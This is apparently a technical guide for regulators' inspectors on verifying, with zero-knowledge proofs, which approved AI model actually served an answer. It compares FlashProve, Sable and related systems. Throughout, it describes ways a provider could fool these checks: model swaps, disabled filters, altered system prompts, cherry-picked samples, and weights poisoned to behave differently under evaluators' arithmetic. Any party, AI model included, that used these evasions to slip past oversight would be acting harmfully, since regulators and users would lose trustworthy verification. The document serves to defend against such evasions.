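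FlashProve has another setting that checks every token of a stored reply. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that this setting made no measurable difference to speed. The inspector should insist on it, although its looser test allows some tokens that are not the model's first choice. Neither setting checks random sampling. FlashProve also has no rule about where an answer ends, so a reply that the provider has cut short still passes the check.

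### DeepProve and a design based on samples

*DeepProve*, which Lagrange Labs released as an end-to-end proof system for language models, proves the whole generated answer at once. Xia and colleagues explain that this avoids making a new proof of the growing text for every token. DeepProve's design therefore comes closer to answering the inspector's question than FlashProve's default does.

DeepProve and FlashProve also use different methods. Xia and colleagues place DeepProve in the GKR family, which uses sum-checks to trace claims backwards through the model and adds a separate polynomial commitment for the weights. FlashProve builds its proof around encoded tables and tests of random entries. The two approaches can overlap, because the same sum-checks work with many kinds of commitment. Sable, for example, combines GKR with Reed–Solomon codes and Merkle trees.

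The largest practical difference is scale. Xia and colleagues list DeepProve results from ordinary processors and two small models, GPT-2 (124 million weights) and Gemma 3 (270 million). Llama 4 Maverick is more than a thousand times larger than either.

Both systems require the model to run in whole-number or similar fixed arithmetic. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), by an independent researcher, proposes a way to avoid this requirement. The provider runs its normal floating-point model and records the values that pass between blocks of the calculation. After the answer is finished, it commits to these records, and a hash selects blocks at random. For each selected block, the provider proves that the recorded output matches what the block should produce from its recorded input, within the rounding error allowed for that input. Errors don't build up from block to block because every check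 starts from recorded values.

FlashProve-Next checks only samples of the calculation, so it proves a weaker statement than a full check would. By default, it guards against answers in which at least half of the calculation, measured by computing work, is wrong. It takes 105 samples from each of three groups, so if half of a group is bad, the chance that every sample misses it is 1 in 2^105. But a provider that skips slightly less than half of the work on every answer passes. Song allows the regulator to set a stricter limit, but lowering it to a tenth raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073.

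## Linking the proof to the approved model and to the answer served

When a proof file passes every check, the inspector knows that weights matching a given commitment turn a given input into a given list of tokens. To establish the identity claim, she also needs evidence that the commitment belongs to the model that passed the regulator's tests, and that the tokens in the file match the text the user received.

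### Who vouches for the commitment

Suppose a provider has approval for a large model but serves a smaller one. The provider commits to the smaller model, labels the commitment with the approved model's name and sends it to the inspector. All its proofs will be valid, because the smaller model did produce the answers. The relation *R* contains only a commitment, an input and an output, not model names or test results. Ticong warns that customers must get a model's commitment from a trusted party that vouches for it. If they get it only from the service they are checking, they have no independent way to identify the model.

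Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a scheme in which the provider makes both the commitment and the proofs. A regulator has to add a step in between, where someone else confirms what the provider committed to. The regulator can then enter the commitment in a public register, so that inspectors, evaluators and customers all check against the same value.

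If the weights are public, anyone can confirm the commitment in Solberg's system by recomputing it from a published copy. If the weights are secret, an evaluator working on the provider's premises could run the commitment program on the copy it is testing and take away only the result. Help Net Security reports that this program takes about 39 minutes for Llama 4 Maverick, which is short compared with a safety evaluation.

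An evaluator who can reach the model only over the internet could wait for the test answers to arrive, then pick some at random and ask the provider to prove them. If the proofs are valid, the evaluator can name the commitment in the evaluation report. The inspector later checks customers' answers against the same commitment, which lets her tell the evaluated model from a modified one, an ability that *AViD Workshop 2026* calls for auditors to have. She cannot learn how serious a modification is, because changing one weight and retraining the whole model both produce an unrelated commitment.

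Evaluators also have to test the whole-number version of the model, because a proof in Sable covers that version and not the original floating-point weights. If they tested only the original, the register would attach their results to a model that nobody had tested. In Solberg's tests of two of his models, the converted versions scored within 1.6 percentage points of the originals on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and within 1.7 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Neither test measures how often a model refuses dangerous requests.

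Song cites research in which poisoned weights turned harmless rounding differences between computing systems into different outputs. In principle, a dishonest provider could use this technique to make a model behave well in the arithmetic evaluators use and badly in the arithmetic used to serve customers. The regulator can close this gap by requiring evaluators to test the converted model itself.

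Besides the commitment, the register entry should give the procedure *F*, including the architecture, the rounding rules and the rule for choosing tokens, because the same weights can behave differently under another procedure. Publishing the architecture reveals nothing that FlashProve would have kept secret, since, as Infobae notes, the system hides only the weights. The entry should also name the evaluator who confirmed the link and give the dates on which approval starts and ends.

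### Updates to the register

Providers revise their models often, and the regulator has to decide in advance what each kind of change requires.

| Change | Effect on the commitment to the weights | What the regulator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | New commitment | A decision on which tests to repeat before approval |
| Stronger compression of the same model | New commitment | Tests of the compressed version |
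| Renewal of the commitment's random values | New commitment to the same weights | Evidence that the weights have not changed |
| New system prompt | None | The new prompt, and tests of the model with it |
| Withdrawal of approval | None | An end date in the register |

FlashProve requires the provider to renew its commitment to the model's weights after a limited number of batches. Each renewal uses new random values, so the new commitment looks unrelated to the old one, and a dishonest provider could swap the model and call it a renewal. To detect a swap, an evaluator could recompute the new commitment on the provider's premises, or the provider could be asked to prove in zero knowledge that both commitments contain the same weights.

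The limit is on the number of batches, so a provider that proves requests in batches of 24 can prove 24 times as many before renewing as one that proves them one at a time. Song's design has no such limit because it checks the encoded weights inside the zero-knowledge proof, so repeated proofs do not gradually expose them.

The end date matters because a proof never expires. If the regulator withdraws approval in March, a proof the provider makes in June against the old commitment will still pass the mathematical checks, so the inspector has to compare the date she received the answer with the dates in the register.

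### Parts of the product outside the weights

In a chat service, the provider adds instructions to the user's text, and other programs may choose the model, look things up or block the answer. A proof covers only the calculation from the input *x* to the output *y*. If the provider changes that calculation, it can no longer prove the answer, but it can change what happens before *x* or after *y* and still produce a valid proof.

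An *adapter* is a small set of extra weights that a provider runs alongside a model to fine-tune it. It changes the calculation, so the provider cannot prove the resulting answer against the original commitment unless the original model would have produced the same text. The model and adapter together need their own entry in the register. A *router* is the software that decides which model handles a request. If it picks an unapproved model, the proof fails in a similar way. But a router could also send the inspector's requests to the approved model and other people's elsewhere, so she has to use accounts that the provider cannot tell apart from its customers'.

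*System prompts*, the instructions that a provider places before the user's text, are part of *x* and are harder to check. A provider could add an instruction to answer every question, however dangerous, without changing the weights, and still produce a valid proof of the answer. The inspector should therefore build the expected input herself from the registered system prompt, her own message and the standard text that separates them, and compare it with the input in the proof.

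Some providers treat their system prompts as trade secrets. Song's design has them commit to the prompt along with the weights, the tokeniser (the program that splits text into tokens) and the sampling rule. The provider can prove that it used the committed prompt without revealing it. This shows only that the prompt has not changed since registration, so the regulator still needs an evaluator to have read the prompt or tested the model with it. When the prompt changes, the provider makes a new commitment to the settings and keeps the commitment to the weights. But in Song's current prototype, it must also repeat a setup proof, which took about an hour on a graphics chip for a model with only 0.6 billion weights.

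Models that reason before they answer raise the same difficulty. Each word of the visible answer depends on the reasoning, so the inspector of a FlashProve-style proof also needs the reasoning tokens, which many providers keep secret. Song's proof covers the reasoning tokens without disclosing them.

*Filters* are programs, often small models, that block dangerous requests or answers. A provider could pass the regulator's tests with a filter running and then switch it off, and every proof would still be valid. The first version of Song's system doesn't cover filters or the summaries that a second model may write of the main model's reasoning. He suggests a separate commitment for each such model. For a filter, the inspector would also need evidence that the provider ran it on the text in question and obeyed the result.

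Many products also let the model use tools, such as a search engine. The software adds whatever the tool returns to the model's input, and the proof shows what the model wrote given that text. Song expressly excludes the truth of tool outputs. If the input says that a web page contains a certain sentence, the inspector needs some other record to confirm it. An agent may call a model dozens of times in one task, so she also needs to know that nobody has removed or reordered the calls. Song's design provides this assurance for the turns of a conversation by including each turn's commitment in the next one.

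### Matching the proof to the text

FlashProve's default setting proves only the last token, so the inspector has to require a proof that covers every token of the reply. She then turns the tokens in the proof back into text and compares the result with the reply she received, character by character. Converting in this direction is unambiguous because a list of tokens gives only one text, while the same text can often be split into tokens in several ways. With FlashProve, she should also apply Sable's rule that a reply must finish with an end-of-reply marker unless it has reached its maximum length.

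The provider could also reply with a stored answer and its old proof. If the earlier request was identical and the model deterministic, the identity claim would still be true, but the inspector would learn nothing about which model is running now. To prevent this, Song's protocol has the client send a fresh random number of at least 128 bits with each request, and the proof must include it. If a system doesn't accept such a number, the inspector can word each prompt so that it is unlikely to have been sent before.

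### Random sampling

Chat services usually draw tokens at random, so the same question can get different answers. FlashProve does not check the random draw, so a provider could generate several answers and deliver the one it prefers. Suppose a model gives dangerous instructions in 10% of its answers. If the provider generates two answers to each question and delivers the safer one, an inspector would see dangerous instructions only 1% of the time, even though every answer comes from the approved model.

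One solution is to approve a model only with greedy decoding, which always gives the same answer to the same input, though customers who want variety may object. Another is Sable's method of deriving every draw from a number that the client supplies. Song's system also fixes the sampling rule and a secret key in advance, but the provider contributes a random number of its own to each request. Song states that the design does not protect against a provider that tries many such numbers until it likes the answer. Sable's method is better for an inspector who measures how often a model misbehaves.

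### Why 192 ordinary replies failed

FlashProve's developers used the whole-number version of the model to score 192 stored replies that a conventional floating-point system had generated. They checked whether each token in a reply was the one the whole-number model ranked highest at that position. According to Ticong, none of the 192 replies matched at every position. The developers did not make full proofs, but a provider could not have proved any of these replies under a strict greedy rule, which requires the top-ranked token at every position.

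This is roughly what small differences would produce over a long text. Solberg reports that FlashProve's greedy token differed from that of the 16-bit floating-point model at 6.8% of positions in one set of Wikipedia text and 9.4% in another. If each token had an independent 6.8% chance of differing, a 100-token reply would match throughout about once in 1,100 cases. The two versions may agree more often on text that the model wrote itself, but even if they differed at 1% of positions, fewer than 1% of 500-token replies would match from beginning to end. Sable's whole-number model agrees with its floating-point original at 86.3% of positions, so it has the same problem.

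The 192 failures therefore show that the two kinds of arithmetic are incompatible under this rule. They are not evidence of fraud, because nobody had substituted a model. An inspector who applied the strict rule to a provider using floating-point arithmetic would see a failure almost every time, whether the provider was honest or cheating, so a failure would not help her tell which.

Proving the floating-point calculation directly would avoid the mismatch but take far longer. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) compares the two approaches for Qwen2.5-14B, an open model with 48 blocks of layers. Proving one token through one block would take an estimated 33.87 hours in floating point, compared with a measured 95.46 seconds in whole numbers. For all 48 blocks, one token would take about 67 days in floating point and 76 minutes in whole numbers. The floating-point estimate includes only the main matrix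 multiplications, so the full proof would take even longer.

A regulator who wants strict proofs must therefore require the provider to serve the whole-number model to everyone, since a version that runs only for inspectors would not show what customers get. A failed proof then becomes useful evidence, because an honest provider can always produce a valid one. Requiring providers to serve this model is a substantial demand. Ticong notes that Anthropic has announced no plans to build FlashProve into its commercial services and describes the code as an unmaintained research artifact. Alternatively, the regulator could accept answers that come close and let providers keep their usual arithmetic.

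### What a tolerant rule gives up

Ticong points out that whether a reply passes FlashProve's looser test depends on the limits set for lower-ranked tokens, and that passing does not show how the text was generated.

Suppose the limits leave a choice between two tokens at one position in ten. A provider could then steer a 500-token answer at about 50 points, choosing among roughly 2^50 (about 10^15) different answers. Many would differ only in style, but one of the choices might be between "safe" and "unsafe". A smaller model trained on similar data could also pass if its choices stayed within the limits.

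Rules that allow for the same rounding error can differ greatly in how many tokens they admit. Song compared two such rules for a model sampling from a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. One admitted an average of 676 tokens at each step, and the other 2.6. Song also estimates that with 16-bit scores and ordinary sampling settings, rounding leaves a token's relative probability uncertain by roughly 8% to 27%. He estimates that 32-bit scores reduce this to about 0.25%, so his system requires them.

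Song's default limit of one half also applies to the generated tokens, so a provider can replace up to 249 tokens in a 500-token reply and still pass. Lowering the limit to a tenth would still allow 49. Song chose the default to catch providers that cut costs, and he does not try to catch a provider that runs the full calculation and then makes small changes to the output. That may satisfy customers who worry about getting a cheaper model, but it should not satisfy a safety regulator, because replacing a few tokens can turn a refusal into instructions.

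There is good evidence that Song's approach detects the cost-cutting it targets. He tried it on about 1.85 million blocks of matrix calculations from five honestly run models, and it rejected none. When he simulated a provider that compressed all the model's matrix multiplications, blocks accounting for 68% of the computation failed, well above the 50% limit.

Before adopting a tolerant rule, a regulator should ask for the same two measurements on whole replies: how many honest replies fail, and how many replies from likely substitutes pass. The substitutes should include the provider's smaller models, earlier versions of the approved model, and a copy fine-tuned to refuse less. The fine-tuned copy is the hardest to detect because it will choose nearly the same tokens as the original on most prompts.

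### Long conversations

FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens at a time, or about 750 English words, counting both the prompt and the reply. A long system prompt could use up all of them. The provider cannot get around the limit by splitting a conversation into pieces and proving each one separately, because every token depends on all the text before it. If the model is given only the last 1,024 tokens, it may well produce different output.

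Other systems allow more tokens. Sable has proved sequences of 16,384 tokens. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* reports that the company Attestable states a window of 16,000 tokens, which it calls a temporary limit. About 16,000 tokens is enough for many chats but not for an agent working through a large body of code or documents.

Because of the length limit, a provider also knows which answers nobody can check. It could serve the approved model in short exchanges and an unapproved one in long ones, and the inspector would never see a failed proof. She should record what share of the provider's traffic is too long to prove, and either find other evidence for that share or report it as unverified.

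### Proofs that arrive after the answer

In all these systems, the provider makes the proof after the model has finished writing. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports that FlashProve takes about 221 to 226 seconds to prove a batch of 24 requests on one H100 chip. At that speed, a single 1,024-token request takes about a minute. By then, the user has read the answer and may have acted on it. A proof can therefore reveal a substitution but cannot block it, unless the provider withholds the answer until someone has checked the proof. A delay of a few minutes might be acceptable for a rare, high-risk request, but few people would accept it in a chat.

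The delay lets an inspector wait until an answer has arrived before deciding whether to ask for a proof, so the provider doesn't know in advance which answers it will have to prove. The provider has to keep the exact input, output and random values of each request for as long as the inspector may ask for a proof.

The inspector also needs a record of what the provider sent. Without one, a provider that could not prove an answer might claim that it had sent different text, and she could not refute this. The provider should attach a digital signature to each reply, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can make. The signature shows who sent the text, but not which model wrote it. If a routing service or an intruder altered the reply on the way, the signature will no longer match, and the inspector will know to look for a cause beyond the provider.

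Finally, the regulator has to set a deadline and decide what a missing proof means. Honest providers will sometimes be late because machines fail. Song aims for an honest provider to fail to produce a proof for at most about one response in a million, and he has providers keep a public log of outages. With failures that rare, the regulator would have reason to suspect a provider that repeatedly had no proof for the answers an inspector picked.

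### A checklist for the inspector

Before testing a provider, the inspector should:

1. Take the commitment and its approval dates from the regulator's register, and confirm that an evaluator linked that commitment to the version it tested.
2. Obtain the registered system prompt, decoding rule and list of adapters, filters and tools, and decide what other evidence she needs for the parts that the proof leaves out.
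3. Find out whether customers get whole-number or floating-point answers. If they get floating-point answers, she needs a tolerant rule with measured error rates, and should treat a failure under the strict rule as inconclusive.
4. Ask what share of the traffic exceeds the length limit.

For each answer she tests, she should:

1. Send the request from an ordinary customer account, with a fresh random number if the system accepts one, and keep the signed reply.
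2. Ask for the proof only after the reply has arrived, and note the deadline.
3. Compare the input in the proof with the registered system prompt and her own message, and the output with the text she received.
4. Confirm that the proof covers every token up to the end-of-reply marker or the stated maximum length.
5. Run the verifier with the commitment that was in force when the reply arrived.

If a proof is missing or fails, she should check the signature and the outage log and ask the provider to explain before she reports a substitution.

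## Which cryptographic and software assumptions the proof rests on

Even when the inspector's software accepts a proof that matches both the register and the reply, she is relying on assumptions she has not checked. She assumes that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any computer to solve, which cryptographers believe but have not proved. She also assumes that the software does what its designers intended. The provider relies on assumptions of its own to keep its weights secret.

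| What they rely on | How to check it |
|---|---|
| Forging a proof takes more computing than any provider has | Recalculate the security level from the published parameters |
| Nobody kept the secret number from the setup, if the system needs one | Take part in the setup, or choose a system without one |
| The mathematical problems behind the commitment are still hard | Follow the research and keep a replacement ready |
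| A hash function can safely replace the verifier's random questions | Fix and review the procedure *F*; in important cases, send random numbers live |
| The equations cover every step of the model | Try to forge proofs; ask for formal verification |
| The verifier program matches the theorem | Recheck accepted proofs with a second verifier |
| The proofs do not expose the weights | Review the prover, fix delivery times and renew commitments |

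### What a security level means

Soundness in these systems is *computational*. The verifier would accept some proofs of false statements, but finding one should take more computation than anyone can perform. A prover with unlimited computing power could, for example, search for a second set of weights that matches the approved model's commitment.

Designers measure the difficulty of cheating in bits. A system has *n* bits of security if each attempt succeeds with probability 1 in 2^*n*. Sable has about 103 bits. All the machines that mine Bitcoin together compute roughly 10^21 hashes a second, or about 2^95 a year. Even if their owners could use them to forge Sable proofs, 2^103 attempts would take around 300 years.

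Solberg lists a separate security level, in bits, for each step at which a cheating prover could succeed by chance, and the lowest one sets the level for the whole system. In Sable, the lowest is 103 bits, and it comes from the step where the verifier checks 153 random positions in the encoded lists. The checks provide 73 bits, and a puzzle that takes the prover about 2^30 hashes per attempt adds the other 30. The puzzle makes repeated attempts require more computation, but a single attempt still has a 1 in 2^73 chance of passing.

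Solberg also knows of no published theorem that covers his exact combination of techniques for opening the commitment, so he combines several theorems himself. The term this affects has 60 bits to spare. All his error bounds are proven, while some designers rely on conjectured bounds, which let them advertise the same number of bits with fewer checks.

Song assumes that a provider computes at most 2^64 hashes over the lifetime of the service, and puts its chance of ever passing off a response that breaks his limits at no more than 1 in 2^40. That corresponds to about 104 bits of security. For a mode of his system that takes its random seed from outside the provider, he assumes at most 2^30 attempts and accepts a risk of 1 in 2^20. This gives only 50 bits, so a regulator would have to make sure that the provider cannot make more than 2^30 attempts.

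She should ask every supplier for the full list of terms and the assumptions behind each. According to noze, the company Attestable states a security level of 100 bits but has published neither parameters nor a soundness analysis, so outsiders cannot check that figure.

### Setup ceremonies

Some commitments based on elliptic curves are secure only if nobody knows the secret number used to set them up. In the widely used KZG scheme, someone picks a secret *s*, publishes disguised versions of *s* and its powers, and then destroys *s*. The commitment to a polynomial *f* is a disguised version of *f*(*s*).

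Suppose *s* is 5 and the provider commits to 3 + 4*X*, whose value at 5 is 23. Anyone who knows *s* can easily find other polynomials that also equal 23 at 5, such as 8 + 3*X*. A provider that knew *s* could therefore commit to one set of weights and later prove answers from another.

To prevent this, operators hold a *ceremony* in which many participants each contribute a random number and then delete it. The secret is the product of all these numbers, so it stays unknown if even one participant is honest. A regulator who takes part doesn't have to trust the others.

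*Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reports proofs for models as large as Llama 2 70B with a commitment of this type. The researchers generated the parameters on their own machine for testing. That is fine for measuring speed, but a provider that generated its own parameters could keep *s* and forge proofs, so an inspector should always ask where the parameters came from.

Other systems have no setup secret that must be destroyed. *NanoZK* uses an inner-product argument over elliptic curves, and anyone can generate its parameters by a public rule. FlashProve and Sable need only hash functions and Reed–Solomon codes, which are also public.

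### Elliptic curves, hashes and quantum computers

In cryptography, an elliptic curve is a set of points with a rule for adding them. Adding a point to itself *s* times is quick even when *s* has 77 digits, but no publicly known method lets an ordinary computer recover *s* from the result in a feasible time. In 1994 Peter Shor found a method that would do this on a sufficiently large and reliable quantum computer. A provider with such a machine could recover the secret behind a KZG ceremony and break the binding property of NanoZK's commitments.

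Shor's method doesn't work on hash functions. The best general quantum attack on them, Grover's search, takes about the square root of the usual number of steps. In principle, that would reduce the 2^103 attempts against Sable to about 2^52, although each step would be slow and most would have to run one after another. A regulator who wants protection against quantum computers should therefore ask for both a hash-based system and a higher security level.

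Old proofs are at less risk than new ones because nobody could have used a machine built in 2036 to forge a proof in 2026. But the inspector has to be able to show that she received the proof in 2026. A timestamp from an independent service would help, as long as its signature doesn't depend on elliptic curves. The signatures on the provider's replies should also avoid elliptic curves, which many common signature schemes use.

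### The joint statement of December 2026

On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. According to their joint statement, the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency.

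They named no algorithm and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They had planned to move their systems to post-quantum cryptography over several years but now intend to finish in the first half of 2027. ČT24's *OpenAI a Anthropic zrychlí zavádění pojistek před zneužitím svých systémů AI* reports that the US National Security Agency had called that week for a faster move to post-quantum cryptography in national security systems, citing recent progress in cryptographic and mathematical research.

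A regulator cannot tell from this whether a particular proof system is affected. The post-quantum standards replace public-key cryptography, which includes elliptic curves and RSA, so the advice to adopt them suggests but does not establish that the problem lies somewhere in that category. Hash-based proofs look safer, because one of NIST's post-quantum signature standards is built from hash functions. But that standard uses the SHA-2 and SHA-3 families, while FlashProve uses BLAKE2b and Sable mostly uses BLAKE3, and the companies said nothing about either BLAKE function.

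A post-quantum scheme can still be flawed. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* reports that Claude found mathematical flaws in HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme, and in a reduced version of the AES cipher. Neither result affected a system in use.

A regime that relies on proofs therefore needs a way to replace its proof system. Replacing the commitments would be harder than installing the new software. Each commitment works with only one proof system, so providers would have to commit to every approved model again, and someone would have to confirm that the weights were the same. A proof of this in the old system would be worthless if that system were no longer sound. To prepare, evaluators could record two commitments when they approve a model, using systems that rely on different mathematical assumptions.

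The model may also have to change. Solberg designed Sable's whole-number arithmetic to keep every value below Sable's prime, and another system might require different rounding. The converted model would then give some different answers, and evaluators would have to repeat at least part of their tests.

The register should therefore list the proof system, its version and its parameters for each model. The regulator also needs the power to suspend a proof system without withdrawing approval from the models, and a rule for what evidence to accept during the suspension. Providers should keep old weights and request records so that they can prove past answers again. None of these measures would restore secrecy if a discovery made old commitments or proofs readable, because anyone who had saved them could try to recover the weights.

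### The attack on Fiat–Shamir

Fiat–Shamir replaces the verifier's random numbers with the output of a hash function. Security analyses usually treat this output as perfectly random, an idealisation called the *random oracle model*. In this model, *Fiat-Shamir Transformation of Multi-Round Interactive Proofs (Extended Version)* shows that, for a broad class of proofs, a prover that computes *Q* hashes raises its chance of cheating successfully by a factor of at most *Q* + 1, even if the proof has many rounds.

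A real hash function, though, is a short public program, so the calculation that a provider is proving could include it. Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov (2025), in *How to Prove False Statements*, used this fact to attack GKR, the layer-by-layer method that Sable and DeepProve use. Earlier attacks of this kind had worked only on proof systems contrived for the purpose, while GKR is a standard construction.

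In general terms, they built a program that computes the hash function itself. The program can then predict the verifier's next "random" question and choose values that give the right answer to that question alone. The verifier therefore accepts a proof that the program produced an output it did not produce. The attack needs no flaw in the hash function. The researchers also showed how to rewrite an ordinary program so that it behaves exactly as before but allows false proofs, so testing a program's behaviour cannot rule out the problem.

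Experts differ in how much the cryptanalysis of Fiat-Shamir worries them. Schneier on Security's *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol* calls it still highly contrived and expects no practical attacks. Cryptography Engineering's *How to prove false statements part 2* (2025) stresses that ideal models can give people confidence in schemes that are completely insecure in practice.

One proposed repair is to choose a hash function that takes too many steps for the program to compute. Another is to restrict which programs a prover may use. An approved-list regime already does something similar, since the regulator fixes *F* in the register and experts can read it. A language model's procedure consists of matrix products, lookups and rounding, and contains no hash function.

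The provider chooses the weights, which help determine what the model computes. In principle, someone might construct weights that imitate a hash function, but the published attack does not do this, and the model would still have to pass the evaluators' tests. Recursion needs a closer look because a program that checks another proof has to compute the hash function. Solberg plans to use BLAKE3 both in that program and for Fiat–Shamir.

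If a case is important enough, the inspector can avoid Fiat–Shamir by sending the random numbers herself, although FlashProve and Sable would need extra software for this.

Ordinary programming errors in this step are a more immediate danger. A disclosure republished on malware.news describes one such class of errors, nicknamed Frozen Heart, which affected several zero-knowledge systems and could let a malicious user forge proofs of random statements.

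### Missing constraints

The verifier checks a set of equations and limits, called *constraints*, that are supposed to describe the model completely. If the designer forgets one, the prover can choose some value freely. For example, when a prover claims that 50 divided by 8 rounds to 6, the verifier checks that 50 + 4 − 8 × 6 lies between 0 and 7. Without that check, the prover could claim that the answer was 6,000.

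Solberg looked for such gaps by trying to forge proofs in his own system, Sable. One forgery used values that wrapped around the prime and changed every token a small model generated. Sable rejects it, but would have accepted it if one constraint had been slightly looser. He also altered the messages in an honest proof one at a time, and the verifier rejected every altered proof. Song's system caught all 14 kinds of cheating he tried.

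Tests like these find only the mistakes that somebody thinks to test for. Axiom, a formal verification company, describes a flaw in Orchard, the part of the cryptocurrency Zcash that uses zero-knowledge proofs to hide payments. The flaw would have let a user spend the same money repeatedly, creating unlimited counterfeit coins in a currency then worth $8 billion. It went unnoticed through four years of testing and audits until a security researcher found it with one of Anthropic's models.

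If an inspector learned of a similar flaw in a proof of inference, she might not be able to tell from her files which proofs were false. They would all lack the same constraint, so the provider would have to prove the answers again with a corrected system.

Solberg's soundness theorem also assumes that every committed weight lies between −127 and 127, which Sable's verifier does not check. Anyone can confirm that a public model's weights are in this range, but a provider with secret weights could commit to larger ones and defeat the safeguards against values wrapping around the prime. Solberg proposes proving the range once per model but has not implemented this. Until that proof exists, an evaluator who recomputes the commitment on the provider's premises should also check the range.

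The evaluator should also check the lookup tables, scales and other constants outside the weights. Sable records these in a separate hash, which the inspector must take from the register. If she accepted the hash from the provider, the provider could substitute its own softmax table and change the model's answers without changing the weights.

### The paper, the Lean protocol and the running code

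Formal verification can rule out mistakes that tests miss, but only in the verified part. Help Net Security reports that FlashProve exists as a paper, a protocol written in Lean and running code, and that its developers do not promise that the three agree.

| Part of FlashProve | Evidence for it | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol in Lean | Machine-checked proofs of completeness, soundness and zero knowledge | The Lean definitions may not express what the developers meant |
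| Lean verifier | Machine-checked proof that it accepts only statements the soundness theorem covers | The same definitions |
| C++ verifier | Same result as the Lean verifier on every test proof | It may accept a forgery unlike anything in the tests |
| Prover | Tests and ordinary code review | It may leak secrets or fail on honest answers |

Lean can check that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but people have to decide whether it is the right theorem. Dalal met this limit in *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, where he used Claude to formalise the main theorems from thirty pages of new cryptographic arguments. He considers the result strong evidence but no substitute for thorough peer review. FlashProve's developers provide an interactive visualiser to help people read the Lean statements. A regulator should pay someone independent of the provider to read them.

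The value of a formal verification also depends on which property it establishes. The Ethereum Foundation describes a Lean verification of SP1 Hypercube, a system that proves the execution of ordinary computer programs. The work covers 62 processor instructions, and the foundation says that "soundness" is a more accurate term than "correctness" for what was verified. Soundness alone does not guarantee that an honest prover can prove a true result, so an inspector cannot conclude from a missing proof that the result was false.

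She should also run the slower Lean verifier on a random share of the accepted proofs, rather than wait for a dispute. A provider will complain if the C++ program wrongly rejects its proof, but not if the program wrongly accepts one. Random checks would give her a chance of catching a wrongly accepted proof.

Mistakes in the prover matter less to her, because a sound verifier rejects false proofs whatever program made them. But they matter a great deal to the provider, because the prover handles the secret weights and generates the random values that hide them. A faulty prover could leak the weights through proofs that pass every check.

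Song labels each technical claim about his system with its status, such as proved in the paper, machine-checked, assumed, measured or still open. A full proof of zero knowledge for the newest version of his prover is among the items still open. A regulator could require similar labels from every supplier.

### What the proofs can leak

Anyone who checks a FlashProve proof can learn details of the model's architecture, such as how many layers and experts it has, which a competitor might find useful. Song wants to hide the architecture too, but in his current version its rough dimensions are still fixed and public.

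According to Infobae, Anthropic has warned that the time taken to make a proof could reveal something about the weights. FlashProve does calculations only for the experts that a token uses, so the amount of work may vary between prompts. An observer who sent many carefully chosen prompts might learn how the model selects its experts. Anthropic did not include protection against this in the first version. A provider could reduce the risk by sending proofs at fixed times instead of as soon as they are ready.

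If values inside the model sometimes prevent an honest provider from making a proof, each failure also leaks information about those values, and Song shows that the leak becomes significant after enough requests. Sable's prover has to stop when certain values leave their permitted range. Solberg found no such case in 3.45 million tokens of ordinary text or in 160 long sequences of random or repetitive input. But someone who knows the weights could search for an input that causes a failure, and a provider could then refuse to prove the answer. If the weights were secret, the inspector could not tell whether the excuse was genuine.

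FlashProve's limit of 688,127 batches per commitment protects the provider's weights and does not affect soundness. At about 224 seconds per batch, one H100 would take nearly five years to reach the limit, but a thousand H100s would reach it in less than two days. A provider proving answers on that scale would have to renew its commitment about four times a week, and each time someone would have to confirm that the weights had not changed.

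## What proofs cost and how many answers to check

Proving an answer takes far more computing than producing it, so the regulator has to decide how many answers a provider must prove. In 2024, proving one run of a model with 81 million weights took about an hour. By November 2026, one H100 could prove requests to a model with 400 billion weights at about nine seconds each. Proving every answer from a busy service would still take more than a thousand of these chips, but the inspector can check a sample instead. If the provider commits to a log before she chooses which entries to check, 299 proofs give her a 95% chance of catching it if it cheated on 1% of its answers.

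### Measured costs

| System and date | Model (weights) | Hardware | What the proof covers | Time or speed | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZKML, 2024 | GPT-2 (81 million) | 128 virtual CPUs | One run of the model | 3,652 seconds | Song |
| zkLLM, 2024 | Llama 2 (13 billion) | One A100 | One pass over 2,048 tokens | 803 seconds | Xia and colleagues |
| zkPyTorch, 2025 | Llama 3 (8 billion) | One CPU core | One token | 150 seconds | noze |
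| DeepProve, June 2026 | GPT-2 (124 million) and Gemma 3 (270 million) | CPU servers | A whole generated answer | 174 and 86 tokens a minute | Lagrange Labs |
| Attestable, August 2026 | Gemma 4 (31 billion) | One H100 | One sequence of 16,000 tokens | 53 tokens a second | noze |
| VerInf, cited November 2026 | Llama 4 Maverick (400 billion) | – | 1,000 tokens | 14.3 hours | Infobae |
| Sable, November 2026 | Qwen2.5 (32 billion) | One RTX PRO 6000 | A whole reply, 4,096 tokens with its prompt; weights not hidden | 92.5 seconds | Solberg |
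| FlashProve, November 2026 | Llama 4 Maverick (400 billion) | One H100 | Requests of 1,024 tokens, in batches of 24 | 110 tokens a second | Help Net Security |

Attestable's figures are self-reported. The company calls them alpha results and has not published its code. It also does not give the total proving time or the memory the prover needs, as noze notes.

Checking a proof takes much less work than making one. A FlashProve proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.78 MB, and the C++ verifier checks it in 17 seconds with 24 processor threads or 21 seconds with one. Because the extra threads save only four seconds, an inspector with many proofs should check them in parallel, one per thread. DeepProve's proofs take 1 to 3.7 seconds to check, and Attestable reports a checking time of less than a second.

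Xia and colleagues give several reasons why proving is slow. AI chips do most of their work in units built for 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, while proofs use numbers of 31 to 256 bits. Until very recently, provers did not use those fast units. The prover also has to encode and hash every intermediate value, and often has to move the values on and off the chip.

Proving requests together takes less time per request because they can share the work on the weights. FlashProve takes about a minute to prove a single request on its own, but nine seconds per request in a full batch. Similarly, *Seal, Then Sample* reports that one proof covering twelve requests takes 6.5 times less time to generate than twelve separate proofs.

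### Which figures are comparable

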